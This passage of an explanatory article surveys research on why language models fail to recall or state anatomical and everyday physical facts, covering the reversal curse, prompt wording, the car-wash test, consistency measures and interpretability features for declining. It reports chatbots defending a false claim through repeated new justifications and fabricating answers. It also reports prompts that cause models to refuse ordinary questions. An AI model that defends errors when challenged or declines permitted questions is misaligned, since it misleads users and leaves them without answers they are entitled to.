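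Part of the gap arises because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tasks, but counts as known only if it passes all four plain questions. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task or question about a fact, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two tasks 99% of the time but all four questions only 66% of the time, so a gap would appear even if recall were no harder than encoding. Real questions about one fact are not independent, so the true effect should be smaller. It also cannot explain the whole gap. When the researchers counted only questions in the same direction as the original text, GPT-5 still recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, not all of them.

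The passage could also have helped the models guess. The researchers tried to choose facts that were not easy to guess from the text, but a hundred words about a subject still narrow the possible answers. The encoding figures are best read as an upper estimate of what the models had stored firmly enough to be useful.

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, started from facts that a model could already produce. To find these, they asked Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each question six times. They treated a fact as missing if none of the six answers was right and as well known if all six were, and left out the rest. They then asked the well-known questions again after adding text to the prompt, such as a request for accurate answers, a story about two students taking a test, or three questions with wrong answers.

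The models now got 4–24% of the well-known questions wrong. Error rates were highest after the wrong examples, but the models made errors even when asked to be accurate. Gemma had correctly called a solid with five flat faces a pentahedron, but now called it a pentagon. An earlier mistake in a chatbot conversation could have the same effect as the wrong examples, so if a user gets an odd answer about anatomy late in a long chat, asking again in a new one may help.

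The researchers put an instruction before the prompt that told the model to be factual despite any problems in the text. This corrected 9–51% of the errors on well-known facts, depending on the model and the prompt, but only 0.8–3.2% of the errors on facts that seemed to be missing. They attribute even these few corrections to mistakes in sorting the facts into the two groups. Asking for accuracy may therefore help a model produce facts it has stored, but will almost never supply missing ones.

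Simhi and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal activity to sort answers into correct ones, errors despite knowledge, and errors from ignorance. Accuracy was about 50% in the milder settings and 60–70% after the wrong examples, compared with 33% for guessing. The activity evidently carries some information about the cause of an error, but not enough to classify a single answer reliably.

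The models also tended to fail on different questions. Of the well-known facts that two models had in common, the overlap between the ones each got wrong was only 0.1–0.36, where 1 means identical lists. If one chatbot fails on an anatomy question, another may well answer it, but that doesn't show whether the first has stored the fact.

### The reversal curse

Recall can also depend on the direction of the question. The foramen spinosum is a small hole in the base of the skull, and the middle meningeal artery passes through it on its way to the membrane that lines the skull. A student who has learned this can say which opening the artery passes through, and also which artery passes through the opening. A language model may manage only one of the two. (The caval hiatus would be a poor example here, because its name gives away the vessel.)

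In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns a fact in one direction can recall it in the other. They used invented celebrities so that the models could not have seen the facts before. They trained GPT-3 further on sentences such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When given the description, the model produced the right name in 96.7% of tests, but when given the name and asked for the description, it scored close to 0%. When the training sentences put the name first, the model could not produce the name from the description, and it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Neither paraphrasing each fact 30 times nor using a larger model helped.

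Models can easily reverse the sentence when it is in the user's message, so faulty logic is not the cause. They have trouble only when they have to retrieve the fact from their weights.

Real facts showed a similar pattern. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private individuals, which could explain part of the gap. They therefore tested models from Meta's first Llama family that had not been through post-training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity. Someone testing a chatbot on the blood supply of the genitals, for example, could similarly mistake the effect of a content rule for a failure of recall.

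The likely cause is that models learn by predicting the next word, which trains them to produce what comes later in a sentence from what comes before. If the training text always names the artery first, the model learns to get from the artery to the opening but not the other way. Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact, and this greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. They also argued that more data alone will not solve the problem, because most facts are rare however much text a developer collects.

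Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied what changes inside a model when such training works. They hid words in the training sentences and had the models fill them in. On facts about invented celebrities, accuracy on reversed questions rose from near zero to 86.4% for one kind of model and 45.0% for another. It was 0% when the models never had to fill in the name that the reversed question asks for.

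The models seemed to store the two directions of a fact separately. Their internal activity for a fact was far from their activity for its reverse, and a probe could not distinguish the step between the two from the step to some other fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues searched only for simple, linear connections, so a more complicated one could exist. If they are right, a model that can answer both questions about the foramen spinosum has in effect learned two facts.

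A test of reversal also needs a proper reverse question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names is not enough, because the relation between them has to change as well. For example, swapping the names in "the artery passes through the opening" gives the false statement "the opening passes through the artery." The reverse question may also have more answers than the original. The vertebral arteries pass through the foramen magnum, the large hole at the base of the skull, but so does the lower end of the brainstem, so a model that names the brainstem when asked what passes through the foramen magnum has not shown a reversal failure.

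Newer models have the same weakness in a milder form. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on questions in the original direction and 74% on reversed ones. When the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were easier than original ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models connect the two names in both directions and that the failure is only in recalling the answer.

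The list may also have helped by letting the model start from the artery. A model that sees "middle meningeal artery" among the options can recall the opening that artery passes through and check whether it matches the question, using the fact in the direction it had learned. Under either explanation, a model can use a stored fact when given a list of options but fail to produce it when asked an open question.

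The problem should be mildest for familiar anatomy, because textbooks give many of these pairs in both orders. A chapter on the skull lists the openings and what passes through them, and a chapter on blood vessels describes each artery's course. If a minor vessel appears only in the chapter on blood vessels, a model might be able to describe its course but not name it when given the opening.

### Letting the model reason first

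Reasoning can help a model answer a factual question, such as the level of the caval hiatus, even though the question has no steps to work through as a mathematics problem does. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had encoded but did not recall directly. It recovered no more than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so it seems to work mainly by helping models find what they have already stored.

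It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro's recall improved by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 still failed to recall 11–12% of the facts.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off to find out why reasoning helps. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B two sets of 1,000 questions and sampled up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning raised the chance of getting at least one right answer for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It did not help more on questions with several steps than on simple ones.

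Part of the benefit came from extra computation. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on first answers still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the length mattered. But real reasoning helped more than filler, and on the first set, filler longer than about 2,000 tokens worsened the results.

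The rest came from recalling related facts. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and named him correctly. It was also correct with reasoning switched off when it was given the facts it had listed, minus the answer. Across both sets of questions, such lists recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Similarly, a medical student who cannot name the tenth cranial nerve may recall it by reciting the first nine.

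This method works less well when the recalled facts are wrong. On the first set, 41.4% of the answers were correct when all the recalled facts were true, but only 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably lead to both false facts and wrong answers, which exaggerates the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. A chatbot that wrongly places the oesophagus at T8 while working out the level of the caval hiatus is therefore more likely to get that level wrong too.

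Reasoning models may not make full use of this ability unless prompted. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compared four of them with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that they do not do their best reasoning for recall by default. Developers can improve recall by training the models on recall questions, as they already do with mathematics. Until they do, a user who gets "I don't know" to an anatomy question has good reason to ask the chatbot to list what it knows about that part of the body first.

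If the chatbot then gives the right answer, it had probably already stored the fact. The evidence is stronger for an arbitrary fact, such as T8, than for one a model could work out, such as the direction in which a muscle pulls.

### From obscure facts to common anatomy

None of these studies singles out anatomy, and most of their questions are much harder than "How many chambers does the heart have?" The models in *Inside-Out* got only about a fifth of the questions right on a normal try. A musician's record label may appear on only a few web pages, while thousands of texts describe the heart. The 40% gap and the 9% of questions with a perfectly ranked answer that the model never wrote therefore don't indicate how often a chatbot will fail on questions about the heart.

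The tests by Calderon and colleagues are somewhat closer, because they compared facts from Wikipedia's most and least visited pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from popular pages and 94.5% of those from obscure ones. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from popular pages and 63.3% of those from obscure pages, so popularity affected recall much more than storage. But popular pages also contain obscure facts. The tests also excluded trivial facts and anything from a page's opening sentences, where an article on the heart would mention the four chambers. Recall of basic anatomy is therefore probably well above 84.6%, though these results don't give an exact figure.

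High exam scores also do not show how many facts a model can produce, because a model that picks 90% of the answers correctly from a list might recall fewer without it. Simhi and colleagues' results apply more directly to common anatomy, because they concern facts that the models had given correctly six times out of six. Misleading text could make a model get even the number of heart chambers wrong, though the small models they tested may be easier to mislead than current ones.

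A recall failure also usually produces a wrong answer rather than a claim of ignorance. Gemma's answers were "pentagon" and "BMW", and very few of the responses Calderon and colleagues collected were refusals. Failed recall can therefore explain why a chatbot wrongly puts the caval hiatus at T10. To claim ignorance, the chatbot must also abstain, which a model can do even when it could produce the right answer.

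## How wording changes answers about ordinary physical facts

A chatbot sometimes gets an easy question wrong, or declines to answer it, because of how the user worded it. If someone asks how many bones are in the arm, "one" and "thirty" are both defensible answers. Anatomists use "arm" for the part between the shoulder and the elbow, which has a single bone, while most people mean everything down to the fingertips. A chatbot that answers "one" has the anatomy right but has interpreted "arm" differently from the user.

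Wording can also lead a model to give the usual answer to similar questions, even when this question is different. Or the question may depend on an assumption that the user leaves out because nearly everyone would make it. Any of these can look to the user like a missing fact. Three odd questions that people have put to chatbots since 2020 help distinguish these causes. Only one is about the body, but all three rely on facts that most people would think too obvious to mention.

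### How many eyes a foot has

In 2020 OpenAI was letting selected users try GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had not yet turned it into an assistant, so it continued whatever text a user typed. To get answers, Kevin Lacker (2020), in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*, put his own questions after five sample questions and answers that OpenAI suggested. Each sample paired a sensible question, such as who won the World Series in 1995, with a confident answer.

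GPT-3 correctly answered that a giraffe has two eyes. Lacker then asked how many eyes his foot had, and it replied, "Your foot has two eyes." It gave a spider eight eyes, which is right for most spiders, but it also gave one eye each to the sun and a blade of grass. In another series, it answered that a pencil is heavier than a toaster. Lacker suspected that no web page compares the two, which is the sort of gap that reporting bias would produce. He concluded that GPT-3 could hold a normal conversation but wasn't quite able to object to a nonsensical question or say "I don't know". He also warned that other prompts could change its behaviour drastically, and noted that his own contained no examples of nonsense.

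Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied that the text before the conversation was decisive. In his view, GPT-3 wrote what the AI in the conversation would say, whether or not it was right. So in that text he described a brilliant AI that answers normal questions but replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he added two nonsense questions as examples.

A blogger tested a longer version of this prompt in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 now replied "yo be real" when asked how many eyes a foot has, but still answered that a chicken has two eyes and a spider has eight. It correctly sorted 14 of 15 nonsensical questions and 29 of 36 sensible ones. The blogger concluded that a slightly different prompt may bring out an ability a model seems to lack.

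The new prompt also caused mistakes. GPT-3 labelled "How does a computer hard drive work?" as nonsense, apparently because both sample questions that began with "How" were nonsense. It answered correctly once the blogger added two sensible "How" questions. It also labelled "Where do people learn to play piano?" as nonsense, which resembled a sample question about rocks learning the piano, but it answered "How do I learn to play piano?" with "Practice." GPT-3's answers evidently depended on how closely a question's wording resembled the samples, as well as on its meaning.

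In 2022, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a reply to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, made a similar case for a short instruction with no examples. One reader agreed that GPT-3 can say "I don't know" but thought its training text made it unlikely to do so unprompted. Another objected that people write "I don't know" on the internet all the time.

Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. He told it to answer the questions it could, reply "I don't know" to meaningful questions it couldn't answer, and reply "yo be real" to nonsense. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" to the unusual but meaningful question of whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system. It also replied "I don't know" to several easy questions, including whether Charlemagne ever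 smoked tobacco and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. It answered seven questions, five of them correctly. Davis judged its performance better than chance but not reliable.

GPT-3 may have been right to decline these questions, although they are easy for people and its replies look like false denials. In another test, Davis asked it some of the same questions with the earlier instruction, which did not offer "I don't know" as a reply. GPT-3 then gave wrong answers to the questions it had previously declined.

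It is hard to rule out that GPT-3 lacked the fact that a foot has no eyes. Few texts would ever state it, and even the improved prompt produced a dismissal instead of the correct answer, none. But GPT-3 treated the foot differently from the chicken once the prompt allowed it to, so it had retained something relevant. More likely, GPT-3 gave a habitual answer, because two is the usual number of eyes and every question in Lacker's prompt received a confident answer. The question also assumed that feet have eyes, and nothing in the prompt suggested that GPT-3 could reject an assumption.

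### Whether mammoths were alive in December

In 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that chatbots often answered "yes" when asked to say in one word whether any mammoths were still alive in December. The last mammoths died about 4,000 years ago. Alexander thought the chatbots did not assume, as people naturally would, that "December" meant last December, and were answering whether mammoths had been alive in any December.

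One of his readers tried variations on ChatGPT, each in a new conversation. ChatGPT correctly answered "no" when the animal was the Japanese otter, last officially seen in 1979, or Steller's sea cow, which died out in 1768. It was also right about Neanderthals, brachiosaurs and steppe bison, and replacing December with March did not change any of these answers. ChatGPT could therefore take the name of a month to mean a recent one, so a general failure to do so cannot be the whole explanation.

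Without the one-word limit, ChatGPT still answered that mammoths were alive in December, and explained that December was "part of their natural environment". It then dated their era to between 2.6 million and 11,700 years ago, so it was not missing the fact that mammoths are extinct. When the reader put the question in slang, ChatGPT ignored the obvious reading and said the answer was yes if "December" meant one in the last few thousand years, which is an unlikely reading.

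The reader argued that chatbots tend to accept what a question seems to presuppose, copy its phrasing, and then justify what they have begun to say. The best support came from a question that left out a word: "Do Black-capped range more over Korea or China?" The black-capped kingfisher lives in both countries, but ChatGPT chose the black-capped chickadee, a North American bird, and claimed that it lives mainly in Korea. ChatGPT always answered correctly when the reader told it not to echo the question, but always made something up when told to avoid every form of the verb "be". Neither instruction gives any information about birds, so the change must have come from how ChatGPT built its sentence.

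A question about numbers had a similar result. The reader asked whether two statements were both false: that chameleons are mammals, and that 30031 is not prime. ChatGPT replied that both were false and that 30031 is prime, although it could normally recognise that 30031 is 59 × 509. After starting with "Both statements are false", it could only continue smoothly by contradicting a fact it had stored.

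This explanation does not show why ChatGPT failed on mammoths but not on sea cows. One possible reason is that people like to point out that mammoths were still alive when the Egyptians built the pyramids. Any question about whether mammoths were "still alive" at some time therefore resembles a familiar piece of trivia, and the usual answer is yes. No similar fact about sea cows is widely repeated. If this is right, ChatGPT was mainly repeating a familiar answer, and the vagueness of "December" let it defend that answer.

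The evidence is thin, since it comes from one person who did not report how often each answer appeared and could not always tell whether GPT-4 or GPT-5 was replying. Still, surprising claims about anatomy that people often repeat could have the same effect. For example, babies are born with kneecaps made of cartilage, but many people have heard that they are born without any. A chatbot that repeats the popular version may still have learned the correct one.

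### Walking to the car wash

The third question has had much more systematic testing. In February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking, which would have left the car at home.

Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one service, repeated the question with 53 of them. Each model had to choose between "walk" and "drive" and give a reason (Wunderlich, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Eleven models chose "drive", the right answer, on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten more times, only five chose "drive" every time, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 33 never did. The models chose "drive" in 106 of these 530 repeated runs, or 20%. A separate company put the same choice to 10,000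 people, and 71.5% said "drive".

The repeated runs also show that a single answer proves little. Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, passed the first time by arguing that walking burns calories, that producing food causes pollution, and that driving is therefore cleaner. It made the same argument in each of the next ten runs but concluded that the user should walk.

Nobody seriously doubts that these models know a car has to be at the car wash. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) tested this by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5, after each wrong answer, how the car would get washed if its owner was walking. Claude corrected itself after 95% of its wrong answers to the bare question. Jo concedes that the follow-up is a strong hint, but Claude had to know the fact already to use the hint.

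Jo also tested which additions to the prompt would help Claude answer correctly the first time, running each version 20 times.

| Added to the question | Runs in which Claude recommended driving |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 of 20 |
| The role and details of the user's car, including where it was parked | 6 of 20 |
| The role and an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 17 of 20 |
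| The role, the instruction and the car details | 19 of 20 |
| All of these and some further background on the user | 20 of 20 |

Telling Claude that the car was parked in the driveway helped less than instructing it to write down the task before answering. With that instruction alone, Claude described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful runs, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Jo argues that once Claude has written that the car must get there, the rest of the answer builds on that sentence. The test covers only one model and one question, but it fits the chickadee case, in which the start of an answer also seemed to determine its conclusion.

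*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested the same kind of instruction alone and within two versions of a longer prompt written for a commercial product. When the instruction was the only addition, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs. With the longer prompts, it answered correctly in none of 20 runs for one version and six of 20 for the other. A chatbot with long hidden instructions may therefore do worse on a simple question than the same model without them.

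Whether reasoning helps is less clear. Grok 4.1, from xAI, chose "drive" in eight of ten runs with reasoning switched on and in none with it off. With reasoning off, a later version, Grok 4.20, also recommended walking, in an answer that Opper published. In IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge*, the IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have reasoning switched off. But in Wunderlich's results, Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was right in only two of ten runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small, cheap Google model, was right in all ten.

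A correct answer may also come from a general preference for driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that a model which always recommends driving will pass the car wash test without considering that the car has to be there. They therefore ask a second question without this hidden requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that accounted for the requirement will change its answer to "walk".

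They first tested seven openly available models, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about trips to a coffee shop, which don't require a car. In every model, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. Needing the car at the car wash made driving somewhat more likely at every distance, but never determined the answer by itself. The six models that failed the original question switched to driving only when the car wash was between 200 metres and three kilometres away. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, passed because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop ten metres away. These results are good evidence that the models habitually judge such trips by distance.

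Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions, each with one version that had a hidden requirement and one that did not, and tested ten models in July 2026. They scored each model by subtracting two percentages:

selectivity = (share of cautious choices when the requirement applies) − (share of cautious choices when it does not)

The cautious choice is the one that would satisfy the requirement, such as driving. Selectivity is how often a model makes that choice when the requirement applies, minus how often it does so when the requirement does not apply, so a model that always chooses it scores 0. GPT-5.4 chose it 92% of the time when the requirement applied and 31% of the time when it did not, for a selectivity of 0.61. The people who checked the questions scored 0.87, though this overstates their performance because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which the checkers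 largely agreed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to match them, with 0.88.

The models in this test usually identified hidden requirements, but in 12–39% of cases they answered as if there were a requirement when there was none, compared with 10% for people. They were still weakest on questions like the original, in which an object has to be at the destination, choosing correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of requirement. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on the car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

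According to Marina Danilevsky, another scientist at IBM, the original question no longer works as a test because it is all over the internet and models have learned it. That may be true of some models and of the exact wording, but *The Carwash Test, Part II* reported in May 2026 that most of the models it tested still failed, and the answers to the question about tyres show that many models have not learned the general lesson. Some of the ten models tested in July were already several months old, so newer ones may do better.

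Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, make the most direct claim that such failures are not due to missing knowledge. They wrote 1,145 questions that each ask for help with something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or cooking raw food in one's stomach, and surrounded the impossible part with distracting numbers. The best of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases, and eight models avoided it in fewer than 30%. Models did worse on questions that contained more numbers. The scores are weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that made a strong model fail.

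Wu and colleagues checked whether the models had the knowledge by taking cases in which four of them had noticed the problem but helped anyway, and asking about the underlying fact without the distracting task. All four models answered correctly more than 90% of the time, so they could state a fact they had failed to act on. But the researchers did not run this check on the cases in which a model never noticed the problem, which were often more numerous. For Claude Opus 4.6, those made up 41.1% of all answers, compared with 13.2% for the cases in which it noticed and helped anyway. Wu and colleagues are probably right that most of the missing answers concern facts the models have stored, since facts such as a slotted spoon leaking are so familiar, but they tested only the cases in which this was easier to show.

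They also found that telling a model to check first whether a task is feasible greatly improved its scores. But such an instruction may simply make a model object more often, and a test containing only impossible questions cannot reveal this. Li and colleagues tried three such instructions on four models, using pairs of questions. Only one of the 12 combinations produced a reliable improvement, and it was small. Similarly, GPT-3 began to dismiss sensible questions when prompted to dismiss nonsense. A chatbot told to be careful about medical questions might likewise start declining ordinary ones about anatomy.

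The car wash failure therefore combines an unstated assumption, that the car must make the trip, with a habitual answer to questions about short distances. Textbook anatomy also has an unstated assumption, that the body stands with its palms facing forward, which puts the thumb on the outer side of the hand. Someone typing at a keyboard sees both thumbs on the inner side. If a chatbot tells that person the thumb is on the outer side, the answer is correct by the textbook but looks like ignorance of basic anatomy.

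### Consistency and accuracy

Anecdotes like these show that wording can change an answer, but not how much it usually matters. Researchers measure this by asking a question in several ways and calculating consistency, the share of all possible pairs of answers that match.

Suppose a tester asks a chatbot in ten different wordings how many chambers the human heart has, and it answers "four" eight times and "three" twice. Ten answers make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The eight answers of "four" make 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 matching pairs, and the two answers of "three" make one. Consistency, the share of pairs that match, is therefore 29/45, or 64%. This is lower than the 80% of answers that are "four" because each "three" differs from all eight of them.

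The measure does not depend on which answer is correct. If the chatbot had answered "three" eight times and "four" twice, its accuracy would have been 20% instead of 80%, but its consistency would still have been 64%. If it had answered "three" every time, its consistency would have been 100% and its accuracy 0%.

Claims of ignorance have to count as answers here too. If the two odd answers had been "I don't know", leaving them out would raise the consistency from 64% to 100%.

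Jacomy and Borra (2024), in *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, compared consistency with accuracy. They asked several models for the birth dates of 128 people from Wikipedia, using 32 wordings that differed only in details such as "exact" or "precise". They set the models to vary their answers as little as possible, so that chance played only a small part. Their consistency measure is close to the share of matching pairs, but it also pairs each answer with itself, which would raise the heart example from 64% to 68%.

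GPT-4, tested in July 2023, had the highest average consistency of the models, at 70.5%, and 54.4% of its individual answers were correct. When all 32 of its answers about a person agreed, it was correct 90.8% of the time. Agreement was a much less reliable sign of accuracy in weaker models. Falcon-7B gave the same date in all 32 wordings for 20 people, and only one of those dates was right. Consistency was also higher for people who were looked up more often on Wikipedia, much as recall was in the tests by Calderon and colleagues.

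A chatbot can also defend the same error through a whole conversation. *That Time ChatGPT Thought You Can Change a Bike Tube* recounts a 2026 exchange in which ChatGPT claimed that a cyclist could replace a bicycle's inner tube without taking the wheel off. This is impossible without cutting the tube, because it is a closed ring around the axle. The cyclist objected several times, and each time ChatGPT gave a new justification, once using terms from topology. If a chatbot defends an anatomical claim when asked whether it is sure, its defence may therefore be poor evidence that the claim is true.

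To attribute a changed answer to wording, a tester also has to know how much the answers vary when the wording stays the same. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) reports asking GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed. GPT-3 gave four confident answers that contradicted one another. If answers about the heart are 64% consistent both when the same question is asked ten times and when it is worded ten different ways, there is no sign that the wording had any effect.

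### How much of the variation comes from scoring

Research on this problem began with models that filled in blanks. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues published ParaRel, a collection of 328 sentence patterns that express 38 kinds of fact, such as where someone was born, in different words. They measured how often a model gave the same answer to two wordings of the same fact, and found poor consistency in all the models they tested, including BERT.

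Two years later, Melanie Sclar and colleagues showed that changing a prompt's format, but not its words, could change a model's score. They varied features such as spacing, capital letters and the punctuation between a label and its text. On one task, the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by as much as 76 percentage points between formats. A difference that large would make a test score meaningless unless the tester also reported how the questions were formatted.

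*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua et al., 2025) argues that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. Hua and colleagues gave seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, questions from six benchmarks in 12 prompt formats. Common scoring methods either look for exact wording or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answers. Both can mark a correct answer wrong because of its wording. When the researchers used another language model to judge whether each answer was right in meaning, scores varied much less between formats and the models' rankings were more stable.

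Such scoring would misjudge many answers about anatomy. A program that accepts only "T8" will reject "the eighth thoracic vertebra", so if one wording of a question produces the longer form, the program will mark a correct answer wrong. Jo had the same problem with the car wash question. The first scoring program searched each answer for the words "walk" and "drive", could not classify answers that discussed both, and reported a success rate of 0% for every version of the prompt. The asterisks Claude used for bold type also prevented some matches until Jo removed them.

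Using a language model as the judge can also introduce errors. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to their paired questions. When they told it about the hidden requirement, it marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to questions where the requirement did not apply. When they gave it only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, its grades matched those of a simple program on all 480 responses. A judge that looks for T8 in every answer about the caval hiatus could similarly reject a correct answer about which vein passes through it.

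The two sides are closer than they seem. Sclar and colleagues' most striking result comes from a fairly small model from 2023, while Hua and colleagues included stronger ones, so some of the disagreement may exist because models have improved. Scoring also cannot explain every difference between answers. "Walk" and "drive" are different answers under any scoring method, and Li and colleagues found the failure with a forced choice that left almost no room for interpreting the answers. For a small set of anatomy questions, the simplest check is for a person to read the answers that seem to conflict and set aside those that differ only in wording.

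### Questions on which people disagree

All of these tests assume that the question writer knows which answer is obvious. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) shows that this is often doubtful. It uses ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, who said whether they agreed with each statement they rated and whether they thought most other people would. Of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up", only 12 agreed with it. The paper also cites audits of common-sense benchmarks in which new raters contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers.

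They then asked 35 models the same questions and scored people and models on how often they agreed with the majority and predicted its view. Twenty-five of the models scored below the median person. The score rewards agreement with other people, whether or not they are right, so a low score does not mean that a model knew fewer facts. Many of the statements are also more like proverbs than claims about anatomy, which a textbook can usually settle.

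Even so, people disagree about physical questions more than a tester might expect. More than a quarter of the 10,000 people who saw the car wash question chose "walk", perhaps because they answered without much thought. Someone testing a chatbot's grasp of basic anatomy should therefore try the questions on people first. If doctors answer that the arm has one bone and their patients answer thirty, bad wording explains why a chatbot gives both answers.

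## How a model comes to say it does not know

When a language model can't recall how many bones the wrist has, it can guess or say it does not know, just as a person can. If it guesses, it will usually state an error with confidence. It can also make a false denial by declining a question it would have answered correctly. Deciding whether to answer is therefore a separate step from retrieving the fact.

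To avoid both bluffing and falsely denying knowledge, a model needs some internal signal of whether it has a fact, because always answering or always declining would prevent only one of these mistakes. Researchers have found at least part of such a signal.

### The default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a more readable stand-in for the model out of 30 million features, which are patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a symptom. They used it to trace which features strengthened or weakened others in producing a particular word. They then changed those features in the original model to see whether its reply changed as the trace predicted.

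One question was which sport Michael Batkin plays. He is not a known athlete. When Haiku continued a sentence about him outside the chat format, it wrote that he plays pickleball. In the chat format, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name.

The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to the chat format switch these on, so declining is the model's default in any conversation. "Unknown name" features, which seem to come on whenever a prompt contains a name, also make declining more likely. The model answers only if this default is turned off by "known answer" features, which become active when the model recognises a person or topic. Michael Batkin's name did not activate them, so the default stayed on. When the prompt named Michael Jordan instead, they became active, the "can't answer"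 features weakened or turned off, and the model answered "Basketball".

The same mechanism can produce confident errors. When the researchers asked Haiku for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous one that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features even though the model did not have the answer. These features seem to track how familiar a name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can answer a particular question about that person.

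To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues made the features stronger or weaker and asked the questions again.

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Stronger "known answer" features | The model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Stronger "known answer" features | The model invented an answer |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Weaker "known answer" features | The model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
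| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Much weaker "known answer" features | The model eventually declined |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Stronger "unknown name" features | The model did not decline |

The last result was unexpected, because the "unknown name" features should have pushed the model towards declining. The researchers also had to change the features far more than they normally vary, and they concluded they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published cases in which it worked. The experiments are good evidence that the default exists in this model, but they don't show how often it causes a false denial in ordinary use.

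### The same signal in other models

A few months earlier, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) had found similar features in two versions of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, and later in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted each one as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they looked for features that were active for one group but not the other.

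Some features worked for all four kinds of name. One was active for "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another for the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*, which doesn't exist.

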